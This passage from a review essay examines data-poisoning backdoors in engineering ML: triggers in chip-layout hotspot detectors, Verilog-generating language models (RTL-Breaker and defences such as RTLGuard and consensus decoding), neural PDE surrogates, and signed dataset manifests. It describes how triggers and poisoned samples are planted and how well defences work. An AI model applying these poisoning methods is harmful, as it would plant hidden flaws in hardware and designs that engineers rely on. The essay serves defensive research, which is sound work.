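| Variants generated per clip | Attack success, smaller network | Attack success, larger network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 84% |
| 3 | 68% | 38% |
| 25 | 23% | 5% |
| 50 | 8% | 4% |
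| 500 | 3% | 1% |

After the full treatment, shown in the last row, the poisoned detectors missed fewer of the hotspots containing the shape than detectors trained on entirely clean data, which had missed 18% and 10% through ordinary error. Among ordinary clips, the share of non-hotspots correctly passed also rose, from 81% to 86% for the smaller network and 92% for the larger. However, the test used only 106 marked hotspots, so one percentage point is about one clip, and each row comes from a single training run per network.

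The main burden is the computing time for simulation. At 0.9 seconds per variant, simulating 500 variants for each of some 22,000 clips would take around 115 days on one processor, and 50 variants would take 11 or 12. The work is easy to divide among many processors, and a company needs to do it only once for a given set of clips. For most companies, 50 variants seems sensible, since the other 450 add only a few points.

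The defence assumes that the person training the detector is honest and can run a trustworthy simulation. A chip company can run one if it has its factory's process data, but someone who downloads the ICCAD 2012 clips doesn't have that data. Liu and colleagues could not use the clips for the attack for the same reason.

Several general-purpose defences against backdoors already existed, and Liu and colleagues considered three of them unsuitable for layouts:

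- Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small change that pushes the model towards one answer. They ran it on their poisoned detectors, and the pattern it produced looked nothing like the real shape. The search can add or delete any pixel, whereas a real trigger has to be a legal piece of metal.
- Fine-pruning removes the parts of a network that stay inactive on clean inputs, then trains the rest a little further. It needs data known to be clean, and in this scenario all the data come from a group that includes the attacker.
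- NNoculation retrains the model on inputs with random noise. Random specks of metal would break the design rules and might turn a good clip into a bad one, which would make its label false.

Only the argument against Neural Cleanse is backed by a test. The objection to fine-pruning holds only if there is no trusted data, which may be too pessimistic an assumption. A company could ask a few trusted engineers to prepare a small clean set, and one of the defences for language models described below relies on that.

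### Poisoned code for language models

Layout comes late in chip design. Engineers first describe what a circuit should do in a language such as Verilog, and software translates the description into logic gates, a step called synthesis. Language models can now write Verilog from a request in plain English. Developers usually fine-tune a general model for this, which means training it further on Verilog examples.

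Many of those examples come from public websites where anybody can post code. *VerilogDB* (2025) describes a collection of 20,392 samples from sources such as GitHub and OpenCores, a site for open hardware designs. Its makers checked the code's syntax and ran synthesis on it. *OpenRTLSet* (2026) offers more than 131,000 modules, each with a link to the repository it came from. The links help trace a bad module to its source, and the checks filter out broken code. Neither the links nor the checks show whether a valid module also does something its description omits.

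In *RTL-Breaker*, Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) tested what an attacker could do with a few poisoned examples in such a collection. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an openly available model from Meta, on public Verilog with 4–5% poisoned samples. For a memory module, that meant four or five poisoned samples beside 95 clean ones. Each poisoned sample paired flawed code with a trigger, an uncommon but innocent-looking word or coding habit that could appear in the request, a comment, a module or signal name, or the structure of the code.

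When the trigger was present, the model produced the flawed version. One flawed memory returned a wrong value at a single address. A flawed buffer lost one data value, and a flawed arbiter (a circuit that decides which component may use a shared resource) made the wrong choice for one pattern of requests. The model also wrote an adder that gave correct sums but used a slower design. Apart from the adder, these samples were not clean-label poisoning, because the code didn't do what the request asked. Checking that requires a test written for each module, since a syntax check doesn't test what the code does.

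The usual benchmark, VerilogEval, showed little sign of the backdoors because its tasks did not contain the triggers. It tests the code a model writes for a series of tasks. In two of the case studies, the backdoored model's scores were 0.97 and 0.95 times those of the clean model. Mankali and colleagues also tried removing all comments from the training data to eliminate any triggers hidden in them, but this lowered the clean model's score by a factor of 1.62.

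*RTL-Breaker* describes the backdoors as reliable and illustrates them with individual designs, but gives no attack success rate. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report one in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, for which they planted an RTL-Breaker trigger in three other models. On VerilogEval tasks containing the trigger, the models inserted the malicious code 82% to 94% of the time.

### Defences on the data, the model and the output

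Cleaning the training data before fine-tuning did little to prevent attacks in the one published test for Verilog. In *SafeTune*, Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues (2026) trained a filter to recognise malicious circuitry from how data flow through the code. A second program scored the wording of each request for risk and chose the safest of several paraphrases. After this cleaning, the attack success rate fell only from 94% to 91% for one model and from 96% to 94% for another. With 125 test prompts, each drop amounts to a few prompts.

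Most of the improvement came from having another language model paraphrase the user's request before passing it on. This reduced the rates to 37% and 40% without any cleaning of the training data, and to 33% and 37% when combined with cleaning. The quality of ordinary code barely changed, but every request needs an extra call to a language model. Results varied a lot between designs. For one small processor, the attack still worked 72% and 64% of the time with both measures in place. Rezakhani and colleagues don't say what share of the fine-tuning set was poisoned, so it is hard to judge how difficult the poisoned examples were to filter out.

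Although the filter performed poorly, some detectors of malicious circuitry have excellent reported results. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) cites one that scored 99% on a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms. It also cites a system that keeps rewriting malicious circuits until a detector misses them, which succeeded 83% of the time. A high score on known examples is therefore weak evidence that a detector will stop an attacker who can test against it. If a handful of poisoned samples is enough to plant the backdoor, a filter may also have to catch nearly all of them to be useful.

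*RTLGuard* is for a company that already has a suspect model, perhaps one that an outside supplier fine-tuned. Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali (2026), in *RTLGuard*, first trained a small "teacher" model on 5,000 trusted pairs of descriptions and code. They then trained the suspect model further, minimising

$$L = L_{\text{code}} + 0.9\,L_{\text{output}} + 0.03\,L_{\text{internal}}.$$

The first term penalises the suspect model for departing from the trusted code. The second penalises it for predicting different next words from the teacher, and the third for differing from the teacher in its internal representations. The defender does not need to know the trigger or see the original training data. The table shows each model's result on the main test set with the teacher that worked best. "Code score" is the share of VerilogEval tasks the model got right on its first try.

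| Suspect model | Code score before poisoning | Code score after poisoning | Code score after repair | Attack success before repair | Attack success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32% | 19% | 46% | 91% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 42% | 18% | 44% | 94% | 18% |
| CodeV-R1 | 57% | 29% | 31% | 68% | 16% |
| Code Llama-13B | 36% | 21% | 40% | 93% | 18% |

The first model did better still with a different technique for updating its weights, reaching a code score of 47% and an attack success rate of 9%. The repair takes one pass over a small dataset and adds no overhead when the model is used afterwards. But the attack in this experiment was crude. Of the 10,000 samples used to poison the models, 8,000 were malicious, and the code scores fell so far that any buyer who ran a benchmark would have noticed. We can't tell from these results how well the method removes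 a subtle backdoor planted with a few samples. The strongest model, CodeV-R1, also never recovered its original quality. Much of the benefit came from the trusted data alone. Ordinary further training on them, without a teacher, cut the first model's attack success rate from 91% to 30%, so it is a sensible first step for a company that has some trusted code and little time.

Semantic Consensus Decoding leaves both the data and the model as they are and changes how the model generates code. Yang and colleagues start from the observation that known attacks tend to hide their triggers in words that don't affect what the circuit must do, such as a request for "clean" code. A small language model strips the request down to its functional requirements. The main model then scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) twice, once for the full request and once for the short one. The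 two sets of scores, $\ell_{\text{full}}$ and $\ell_{\text{short}}$, are combined as

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{short}} + e^{-\beta D}\left(\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{short}}\right),$$

where $D$ is the root-mean-square difference between them and $\beta$ sets the strength of the defence, normally 1.5. If the two versions nearly agree, with $D = 0.1$, the full request keeps 86% of its influence. If they differ sharply, with $D = 2$, it keeps 5%, and the model works almost entirely from the short version.

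The method cut the average attack success rate across three models and three kinds of attack from about 89% to 2.2% on VerilogEval, and from about 93% to 1.4% on a second benchmark. Paraphrasing did much worse against the RTL-Breaker trigger, which still worked about half the time on VerilogEval, presumably because a paraphrase often keeps a word of similar meaning. The average quality of the code stayed the same or improved. Stripping the request takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, and the main model must process two requests instead of one, but a model with seven billion parameters still generated 512 tokens in about 1.5 seconds on a single graphics card. The method needs the model's scores for every possible token, so it suits companies that run the model themselves.

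Yang and colleagues also derive an upper limit of $1/(\beta e)$, or about 0.25 at the normal setting, on how far any trigger can shift the scores. The proof assumes that $D$ is about as large as the shift the trigger causes, which need not be true because $D$ averages over the whole vocabulary. If a trigger raised the score of one token by 10 in a vocabulary of 100,000, $D$ would be only 0.03 and about 95% of the increase would remain. The measured success rates are better evidence than the theorem.

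A more practical worry is a trigger that looks like a real requirement. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the extractor would keep it, but consider such triggers unlikely because the attacker can't control what users ask for. Yet two of the RTL-Breaker case studies used triggers that could easily be part of a genuine specification, one a signal name and the other a common way of timing a circuit. The tests of Semantic Consensus Decoding covered only a descriptive word from that family of attacks. As an extreme alternative, the researchers tried using only the module's name and its list of inputs and outputs, which stopped every attack but reduced the share of tasks solved from 46% to 17%.

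### Does a fixed number of poisoned records suffice?

A bigger dataset does not seem to make a language model safer from poisoning, although all these experiments describe poisoning as a percentage, which suggests that it would. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. The number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly the same throughout, and they saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. According to a summary by two of the researchers, Davies and Gal (2025), as few as 250 documents were enough, although the largest model had over 20 times as much training data as the smallest.

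This result suggests that collecting more public code may not protect a Verilog model, since someone could post 250 files without attracting attention. However, it doesn't establish how many poisoned files an attack on a Verilog model would need. Yang and colleagues found that the average attack success rate rose from 46% when 1% of the samples were poisoned to 97% when 10% were, but they always used the same dataset of about 12,000 samples. The number of poisoned samples therefore rose with the percentage, from about 120 to 1,200, and the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

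The number 250 does not carry over to hotspot detectors or airflow models either. Those are usually much smaller networks that learn from images or physical fields. A hotspot clip still shows the defect that the trigger is supposed to hide, whereas little else in a text contradicts a rare trigger phrase. In the larger hotspot experiment, 250 clips would have been 0.14% of the clean data, about the level at which the detector was only starting to go wrong. In the ML4CFD competition, 250 records would have been more than twice the size of the whole training set.

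The absolute number of poisoned clips may matter for layouts too. The *Bias Busters* attack had a poisoned fraction of 9.9% and succeeded 81% to 84% of the time. The earlier attack had a poisoned fraction of only 4.1% but used more than three times as many poisoned clips, and it succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. However, the comparison proves little, because the two datasets had very different shares of hotspots and the training gave extra weight to hotspots in one of them. Settling the question would require keeping the number of poisoned clips fixed while enlarging the clean dataset. Until that is done, the owner of a layout archive should not assume that the archive's size protects it.

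### What ordinary design checks would catch

The attacker designs a hidden hotspot to pass the design-rule check, but a full lithography simulation would still reveal it, because the backdoor changes the detector's output and not the physics. The danger therefore depends on whether the company uses the detector to choose which areas to simulate, as Samsung did. A company that simulates the whole final layout would find the defect and lose only the time spent on repairs. Otherwise the defect reaches the factory and fewer of the finished chips work, which is expensive and noticeable.

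The researchers who demonstrated the attack differ somewhat on how much harm flawed Verilog could do. Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, who all worked on RTL-Breaker, write in their review that such changes can evade standard functional checks. Mankali and colleagues are more cautious in the original paper, conceding that chip companies test all code, whoever wrote it, and often compare it with a reference model of the intended behaviour. An attacker would therefore need a flaw that appears only under conditions the tests are unlikely to reach.

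By that standard, several of their examples pose little risk. The flawed arbiter goes wrong for one of 16 possible request patterns, and the flawed memory at one of 256 addresses. An engineer can test all of those in moments. Random tests would almost certainly miss a flaw that depends on one particular 64-bit value, because there are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ such values. A formal equivalence check, which proves mathematically that two designs behave identically, would still find it, provided that the reference design is correct and did not come from the same language model.

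The slower adder behaves correctly, so the harm is limited to a somewhat worse chip. The adder would pass both tests and an equivalence check. Timing analysis, a routine step after synthesis, would show the delay, but engineers would act on it only if the circuit missed its speed target.

The malicious code that Yang and colleagues used in their tests is harder to catch. It adds a register that copies the module's inputs, and someone with access to the finished chip might recover that data by measuring, for example, the chip's power consumption. The register has no effect on the module's outputs, so functional tests and output comparisons would not reveal it. The researchers think reviewers could easily overlook the code because it is only two lines long. But a register whose value is never used is unusual, and a program that looks for unused signals has a fair chance of flagging it. Someone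 then has to read the warning and find out why the register is there.

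## Judging the harm in simulation-based design

A hotspot detector outputs a yes or a no, whereas a surrogate model of airflow outputs a number or a field of numbers, which engineers use to compare designs. An attacker who could alter these predictions might make a worse shape look better. *Wrong-Physics Backdoors in Neural PDE Operators* (Liu and Liang, 2026) is the most direct test of whether poisoned simulation data can do this.

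### A valid solution to the wrong problem

Researchers often solve the same cases several times with different physical settings. An archive might hold 1,000 starting flows, each solved at five viscosities (viscosity measures how strongly a fluid resists flowing). To train a model for one viscosity, somebody runs a script that pairs each starting flow with its solution at that viscosity. The attacker changes some pairings so that a marked starting flow comes with its solution at another viscosity. That solution looks normal because the solver did compute it.

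The models in the experiments are neural operators, which take one field as input, such as the flow at the start, and return another, such as the flow a moment later. Let $z$ be one case, $R(z)$ the array of numbers that the model reads, and $G_\lambda(z)$ the solver's solution when the physical parameter is $\lambda$. A clean training pair is

$$\bigl(R(z),\; G_{\lambda_{\text{right}}}(z)\bigr),$$

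and the attacker replaces it with

$$\bigl(T(R(z)),\; G_{\lambda_{\text{wrong}}}(z)\bigr),$$

where $T$ adds the trigger. In the one-dimensional tests the trigger was a narrow bump. On a grid of 64 points it raised one value by the bump's full height, the two neighbours by a little over half of that, and the next two by about a tenth. The solver never processes the bump, because the attacker adds it to the stored array afterwards. The models don't receive the viscosity as an input either. They can therefore learn a simple rule, which is to predict the right viscosity's flow when there is no bump and the wrong one's when there is.

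The answer is correct only for a viscosity that nobody asked about, so this is not clean-label poisoning. It would still pass a check of whether the output looks like a real flow. Liu and Liang compared each attacked model's output with the solutions for both parameters, and in all six of their main results it was closer to the solution for the wrong parameter. Comparing the output with the solution for the intended parameter therefore exposes the switch, but only if the check uses a marked input. Liu and Liang expect that signed records binding each array in the training data to its parameter would stop the attack.

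The attacker needs privileged access. Liu and Liang assume that the attacker can write to the stored arrays or to the index that joins them, that the archive already holds solutions for another parameter, and that identifiers show which solutions belong to the same case. The attacker doesn't run the solver or touch the training program. An archive administrator or someone who writes a conversion script could meet these conditions, but a member of the public who downloads the data would not. The attack also wouldn't work on an archive that holds each case only once, because there is no second solution to swap in. However, scripts that join data are common in industry. *Toward Generalizable Graph Learning for 3D Engineering AI* (Son, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026), from the software company Siemens, describes automotive engineering data as scattered across tools, teams and configuration definitions.

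### The controls and the measures

A model can give wrong answers when the bump is present without having learned the switch. The bump alone might cause the errors, or training on the false answers might have made the model less accurate in general. Liu and Liang therefore altered the records in five ways. The table gives the results for the Burgers equation, a simple one-dimensional model of a fluid, with 40% of the records altered each time.

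| Mode | What an altered record contains | Clean error | Attack success rate | Distance from the wrong-viscosity solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter switch (the attack) | Bump, and the same case's wrong-viscosity solution | 0.007 | 100% | 0.008 |
| Clean-label | Bump, and the correct solution | 0.006 | 0% | 0.757 |
| Label-only | No bump, and the same case's wrong-viscosity solution | 0.244 | 0.3% | 0.546 |
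| Shuffled backdoor | Bump, and another case's wrong-viscosity solution | 0.038 | 100% | 0.359 |
| Shuffled label-only | No bump, and another case's wrong-viscosity solution | 0.339 | 31% | 0.473 |

Clean error is the size of the mistake on an ordinary input divided by the size of the correct field, so 0.007 is less than 1%. For an input with the bump, two distances matter:

$$e_{\text{right}} = \frac{\lVert f - G_{\lambda_{\text{right}}}(z)\rVert}{s}, \qquad e_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{\lVert f - G_{\lambda_{\text{wrong}}}(z)\rVert}{s}.$$

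Here $f$ is the model's prediction and $s$ is the size of the larger of the two solutions. An attack counts as successful on a test case if $e_{\text{wrong}} < e_{\text{right}}$. The margin is $e_{\text{right}} - e_{\text{wrong}}$.

This definition of success is lenient, since a prediction only has to be nearer to the wrong solution than to the right one. The shuffled backdoor also scores 100%, yet its predictions are over 40 times as far from the intended target as those of the real attack. Presumably that model learned to predict a generic high-viscosity flow whenever the bump is present. An attacker who wants a believable prediction for a particular design needs the matched pairs. Liu and Liang therefore count an attack as a precise switch only if the success rate is high, the prediction is close to the wrong solution and the clean error stays low.

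The label-only control shows what the trigger contributes. Without a bump to tell the two kinds of record apart, the false answers spoil the predictions for ordinary inputs, and any test set would reveal the damage. The clean-label control shows that the bump does nothing by itself, but it doesn't show that clean-label poisoning fails on surrogate models. In the hotspot attack, Liu, Tan and colleagues put their shape only on harmless clips, so the shape predicted the label. Liu and Liang describe no such selection, so the bump in their control probably predicted nothing.

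### What the attack achieved

Liu and Liang ran 476 campaigns, each a combination of equation, model and attack settings, with three training runs per campaign, or 1,428 runs in total. They tested the attack in 300 campaigns and used the other 176 as controls. The main results cover two kinds of neural operator. The Fourier Neural Operator (FNO) processes a field as a sum of waves, while DeepONet combines one network that takes the input with another that takes the location.

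| Equation | Model | Parameter, right → wrong | Poisoned fraction | Clean error | Attack success rate | Distance from wrong solution | Distance from right solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | FNO | 0.01 → 0.4 | 40% | 0.0066 | 100% | 0.008 | 0.759 |
| Burgers | DeepONet | 0.01 → 0.4 | 50% | 0.2215 | 100% | 0.031 | 0.763 |
| Advection-diffusion | FNO | 0.02 → 0.8 | 40% | 0.0034 | 100% | 0.006 | 0.876 |
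| Advection-diffusion | DeepONet | 0.02 → 0.8 | 50% | 0.0841 | 100% | 0.017 | 0.870 |
| Navier-Stokes, two-dimensional | FNO | 0.001 → 0.2 | 30% | 0.0189 | 100% | 0.037 | 0.262 |
| Navier-Stokes, two-dimensional | DeepONet | 0.001 → 0.15 | 50% | 0.0501 | 86% | 0.181 | 0.281 |

Advection-diffusion describes a substance that drifts and spreads, and the Navier-Stokes equations describe real fluid flow. On both, the FNO switched in every test case. Its errors on ordinary inputs were 0.0034 and 0.0189, compared with 0.0024 and 0.0154 in the clean-label controls, so the backdoor reduced accuracy very little.

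DeepONet did worse. On Burgers, it switched to the wrong solution, but its error on ordinary inputs was 22%, and few engineers would accept such a model. Liu and Liang don't claim that this attack was stealthy. On Navier-Stokes with a wrong viscosity of 0.05, DeepONet's predictions stayed closer on average to the right solution than to the wrong one in all nine attack settings tested. Three other kinds of network, tested less thoroughly, had attack success rates between 67% and 100% on the three equations.

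The poisoned fractions in the table are very high, but the attack often worked with far less poisoned data. With the FNO on advection-diffusion and a wrong parameter of 0.2, poisoning 5% of the 1,000 training records gave a 100% success rate and a clean error of 0.003. The visibility of the bump mattered more than the poisoned fraction. On Burgers with a wrong viscosity of 0.05, a bump 0.05 high failed completely at poisoned fractions of 5% and 10%, and worked on only 1% of test cases at 40%. A bump 0.20 high worked on 99.8% of test cases at a poisoned fraction of 5%.

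When the attack failed at 40%, clean error rose to 0.107, and the predictions for marked inputs ended up about a third of the way from the right solution to the wrong one. The bump was apparently too faint for the model to detect, so its predictions fell between the two sets of answers. An attacker who makes the bump too faint therefore gets a visibly worse model and no backdoor. But Liu and Liang concede that a taller bump is easier for a screening program to find.

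### How far this is from a real design

These problems were small and artificial. The two-dimensional case has a 24-by-24 grid, or 576 points, while an ML4CFD record has about 179,000. Nobody has tried the attack on an industrial archive. Liu and Liang say that the trigger might need a different strength on larger grids, and that claims about deployed systems would need a separate study.

The paper's experiments also didn't include a design loop. The substitute for a design decision was a check of which of the two solutions each prediction was closer to, and no shape changed as a result. The paper describes a hypothetical case in which a poisoned model assumes too high a viscosity and so could lead an optimiser to accept a wing on which the airflow separates in reality. This would require the trigger to be in the inputs describing the wing, and the experiments don't show how a bump in an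 array would correspond to a shape that someone could submit or an optimiser could reach.

The wrong parameters were also extreme, at 40 to 200 times the right value in the main results. On Burgers and advection-diffusion, the predicted field was wrong by about 76% to 88%, and a single simulation of the chosen design would expose an error that large. With a less extreme wrong viscosity of 0.05 on Navier-Stokes, the FNO's prediction was still closer to the wrong solution, though the margin shrank to about 0.05. Smaller errors may be more worrying for industrial design, because an error of a few percent can change which design ranks best.

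### Choosing the wrong airfoil

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a designer is choosing between two airfoils, A and B. B has 2% more drag, so the designer should choose A. The surrogate model predicts the drag of one airfoil exactly but has a 3% error on the other.

| | Drag of A | Drag of B | Airfoil chosen | Simulating the chosen airfoil gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.0100 | 0.0102 | A | 0.0100 |
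| Model 3% too low on B | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | B | 0.0102, about 3% above the prediction |
| Model 3% too high on A | 0.0103 | 0.0102 | B | 0.0102, exactly as predicted |

If B's true drag is larger by a fraction $d$ and the model underestimates it by a fraction $b$, the order flips when

$$(1+d)(1-b) < 1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad b > \frac{d}{1+d}.$$

For $d = 0.02$, an error just under 2% is enough. If A and B belong to a test set of 100 airfoils and the model is exact on the other 98, its average error is 0.03%.

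A final simulation can miss the attack in the last row of the table, which makes the best design look bad. Engineers normally simulate only the winning design, so they would see a discrepancy if an attacker had made a bad design look good. But they don't simulate a good design that was rejected, and the prediction for the design they chose turns out to be correct. Simulating a few of the rejected candidates as well would help. The harm in this example is modest, since the company still gets a sound airfoil, with 2% more drag than it could have had.

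AirfRANS and ML4CFD both acknowledge that ranking matters. Yagoubi and colleagues also note that small errors in the fields at the surface can add up to a large error in the force. They scored the order of the predicted drags by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one. In their worked example, the baseline network scored 0.96 for lift and −0.04 for drag, so it ranked lift well but drag no better than chance. A model in the same example gets full marks for drag ranking at 0.8, which, for values with a roughly bell-shaped distribution, corresponds to about one pair in five being in the wrong order. A model can therefore get a good leaderboard score and still rank some designs in the wrong order.

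### Why optimisers find a surrogate's errors

An optimiser tries many shapes and keeps the one with the best prediction. That shape may be good, or the model may have overestimated it, and the optimiser has no way to distinguish the two. The winner's prediction is therefore biased even when the model is unbiased overall. For example, if 1,000 shapes have the same true drag and the model's errors are random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, the lowest prediction will typically be about 3% too low.

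A real search does worse than this, because it can keep moving towards designs where the model fails. Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *ShapeBench*, a set of aerodynamic design tasks. Their airfoil surrogate has an average drag error as low as 0.37% in smooth flow. When they used it to maximise the ratio of lift to drag, the best designs had a predicted ratio of about 360, but a conventional airfoil program gave 327, or 9% less. Four different optimisation methods arrived at nearly the same airfoil and had the same drop, so agreement between optimisers is not evidence that the surrogate is right.

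That result was obtained with safeguards, including a minimum model confidence of 90%. Without them, the search produced thin, strongly curved airfoils with meaningless predicted ratios of 400 to 700. In another task, the optimisers produced a stubby aircraft with a predicted drag coefficient of 0.003 to 0.004, against 0.027 for a reference design. When Fazliani and colleagues banned stubby shapes, the search moved to another part of the design space where the predicted drag was again implausibly low.

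Surrogate predictions were more accurate when the task was to minimise an airfoil's drag averaged over six flight conditions. For the four best designs, they were within 0.5% of the conventional program's results and gave the correct ranking. One likely reason for the larger gap in the other task is that errors in lift and drag compound when one is divided by the other.

Random testing can miss large errors that a deliberate search would find. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) searched for inputs that cause large errors in surrogate models of a heat exchanger for nuclear plants. By changing a few of the 102 inputs within physically allowed limits, they raised the error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%, depending on the model. Random changes of the same size almost never had such an effect. The attack targeted finished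 models trained on clean data, but it shows that a model can score well on tests and still make large errors.

None of these studies involved poisoned data, but they make it more plausible that an optimiser would find a region of falsely low predicted drag without a marked input from the attacker. Ordinary surrogate errors would also help hide the poisoning, because a team that is used to losing 9% when it checks its best design is unlikely to investigate a loss of 3%.

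One way to reduce errors that don't come from tampering is to penalise designs whose predictions are uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict both drag $\mu$ and its own uncertainty $\sigma$. The optimiser then minimises $\mu + w\sigma$, where a more cautious engineer chooses a larger weight $w$. In the paper's two airfoil problems, this reduced the prediction errors of the final designs. The method should help most where training data are sparse. It may help less against poisoning, because consistent false records could make the model confident about the wrong shapes.

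### How few records it takes

The table converts poisoned fractions into numbers of files for the 103 training simulations of ML4CFD and the 1,000 simulations of AirfRANS. To reach a poisoned fraction $p$ in a dataset of $n$ clean records, an attacker has to either change $np$ existing records or add $np/(1-p)$ new ones, which is a larger number.

| Poisoned fraction | Records to change out of 103 | Records to add to 103 | Records to change out of 1,000 |
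|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| 20% | 21 | 26 | 200 |
| 30% | 31 | 44 | 300 |
| 40% | 41 | 69 | 400 |

Even the options that need a lot of computation are feasible. At 1,500 seconds per simulation, 44 extra records would take a little over 18 hours of solver time. Getting the records accepted would be harder than generating them.

Selecting a subset of a dataset can also increase the proportion of files an attacker has altered. The ML4CFD organisers took their training set from a small AirfRANS subset and kept only simulations within a certain range of Reynolds numbers (a measure that combines speed, size and viscosity). Five altered files would be 0.5% of the full AirfRANS dataset, but if all five were selected, they would be almost 5% of the 103 airfoils in the training set. The proportion can be even higher among the records relevant to a particular design. If only ten of the 103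 airfoils were about as thick as the one a designer wants, and two of those ten were false, a fifth of the relevant evidence would be false.

With so few records, the choice of which ones to include can influence a design even when every answer is correct. In *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* (2026), the same kind of search produced distinctly different results with four surrogates trained on different data. Two of the surrogates had 500 training shapes each, but one of those sets was random and included unrealistic shapes that were of little use for training.

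It remains unclear whether five records out of 103 would be enough for a backdoor. Liu and Liang always used 1,000 training records for the one-dimensional equations and 128 for Navier-Stokes, so their results don't show how much an attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned records and how much on their number. The successful attacks at 5% used 50 poisoned records. On Navier-Stokes, poisoning 20% of the records, or about 26, gave a 100% success rate with the FNO. A small targeted error, such as 3% on one kind of airfoil, might well need fewer records than a backdoor. The attacker could also accept less damage to lower the risk of discovery, a trade-off that *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) examines for models that predict numbers.

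## Publishing a competition dataset that others can check

In the invented airfoil competition described earlier, the records had their worst gaps at the beginning. A host can close many such gaps before publication by recording how the data were made and making later changes visible. The measures below are in the order a host would take them.

### Recording how the data were made

The host should first publish everything that produced the records: the solver and its version, the settings, the scripts and the random seeds. For an airfoil dataset, the settings include the mesh, the turbulence model and the rule for stopping the calculation. A random seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices, so a second run with the same seed makes the same choices. An outsider can then repeat a simulation and compare the result with the published record.

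The description should also give the rule for choosing records. For ML4CFD, Yagoubi and colleagues name the AirfRANS subset they used and the range of Reynolds numbers they kept, 3 to 5 million. Anyone can apply that rule to the public dataset and check whether it selects the same 103 simulations. The organisers also planned to adapt the data slightly, and outsiders can check such a change only if they have the script that made it.

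The ICCAD 2012 hotspot set was published without design rules or lithography settings, so Liu and colleagues could not use it to confirm that the layouts they had altered were still hotspots. They built their own set of 10,403 clips instead. In each clip they laid out a grid of wires, placed vias (vertical connections between layers) at random crossings, and removed the vias that broke the design rules. A commercial program, Mentor's Calibre, then added small shapes that help the vias print, and simulated the result. A clip counted as a hotspot if any measured edge of a via printed more than 2 nanometres from its intended position.

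That 2-nanometre limit matters as much as the program, because without it a reviewer who gets a different label can't tell whether somebody falsified the original or used a different limit. A clip whose worst edge is off by 2.1 nanometres is a hotspot under this limit but harmless under a limit of 2.5. To repeat the work exactly, a reviewer would also need the random seed, the same version of Calibre and a licence to run it. AirfRANS is easier to check because it uses OpenFOAM, which is free.

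### When the generator is a trade secret

A chip factory has good reasons to keep its lithography settings secret. The settings take long and expensive tuning, and a competitor could learn from them what the factory's process can and can't print. A competition host that insisted on full openness would probably get very little industrial data, but there are options between full openness and secrecy.

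A third party, such as a university, can hold the generator in escrow and use or release it only under agreed conditions, for example when several users dispute a label. This takes little work until there is a dispute. However, an unopened package may turn out to be incomplete, so the third party should regenerate a few records on the day it receives the package.

Alternatively, an outside auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, reproduce a random sample of the records and publish how many matched. Users learn more from this than from escrow, although they must trust the auditor. The auditor must draw the sample, since a company with something to hide would choose harmless records.

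The company can also release a subset made with settings it is free to disclose, such as those of an old manufacturing process. Anyone can check that subset, but doing so reveals little about the rest of the data, because an attacker who knows which records are open to checking won't alter them. For a contest like ICCAD 2012, an auditor seems the best choice, perhaps with a small open subset where teams can try out their own simulations.

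### Writing the manifest

Once the records are final, the host lists them in a manifest with their fingerprints, which are codes that a hash function computes from the files. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 64-character code. The code begins with 2cf24dba for the word "hello" and with 185f8db3 for "Hello". The same file always gives the same code, and there is no publicly known practical way to make a different file with the same code.

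Here is part of an invented manifest for an airfoil dataset, with the fingerprints cut to eight characters:

| Record | Shape file | Airflow file | Air speed | Solver settings file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 057-A | 3f9a61c2 | b21c07e8 | 40 m/s | 90d4aa17 |
| 057-B | 3f9a61c2 | 77de5b30 | 60 m/s | 90d4aa17 |
| 058-A | c05e7d94 | 1a86f3bd | 40 m/s | 90d4aa17 |

Each row of the manifest links an input, an answer and a physical parameter to one record identity. Suppose somebody swaps the airflow files of 057-A and 057-B, which is roughly how the wrong-physics attack works. Both files are genuine and their fingerprints are still in the manifest, so a user who checks only that every file is listed will find nothing wrong. Checking row by row will show that the file now attached to 057-A belongs to the run at 60 m/s.

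It is safest to check each record against its row when the training program reads it, because some errors can arise after the download. Liu and Liang name several points at which an answer can lose its connection to its parameter, including when results from many runs are merged, when stored solver output is reused, and when index files join inputs to answers. Most of the popular download scripts for two older face datasets ignored the fingerprints, so it would help if the host supplied a loading script that stops at the first mismatch.

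### Signing it

Fingerprints alone don't stop a thief who has the host's upload password, because the thief can replace the manifest along with the data. A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys. The host keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. If row $i$ of the manifest is

$$r_i = \bigl(\text{identity}_i,\; H(x_i),\; H(y_i),\; \lambda_i,\; H(c)\bigr),$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $x_i$ the input, $y_i$ the answer, $\lambda_i$ the physical parameter and $c$ the settings file, then the host computes

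$$m = H(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n), \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}(m, \text{private key}),$$

and publishes $s$ with the data. A user recomputes $m$ from the downloaded files and uses the public key to test whether $s$ fits. Changing a single digit in any record changes $m$, and nobody can make a new $s$ without the private key.

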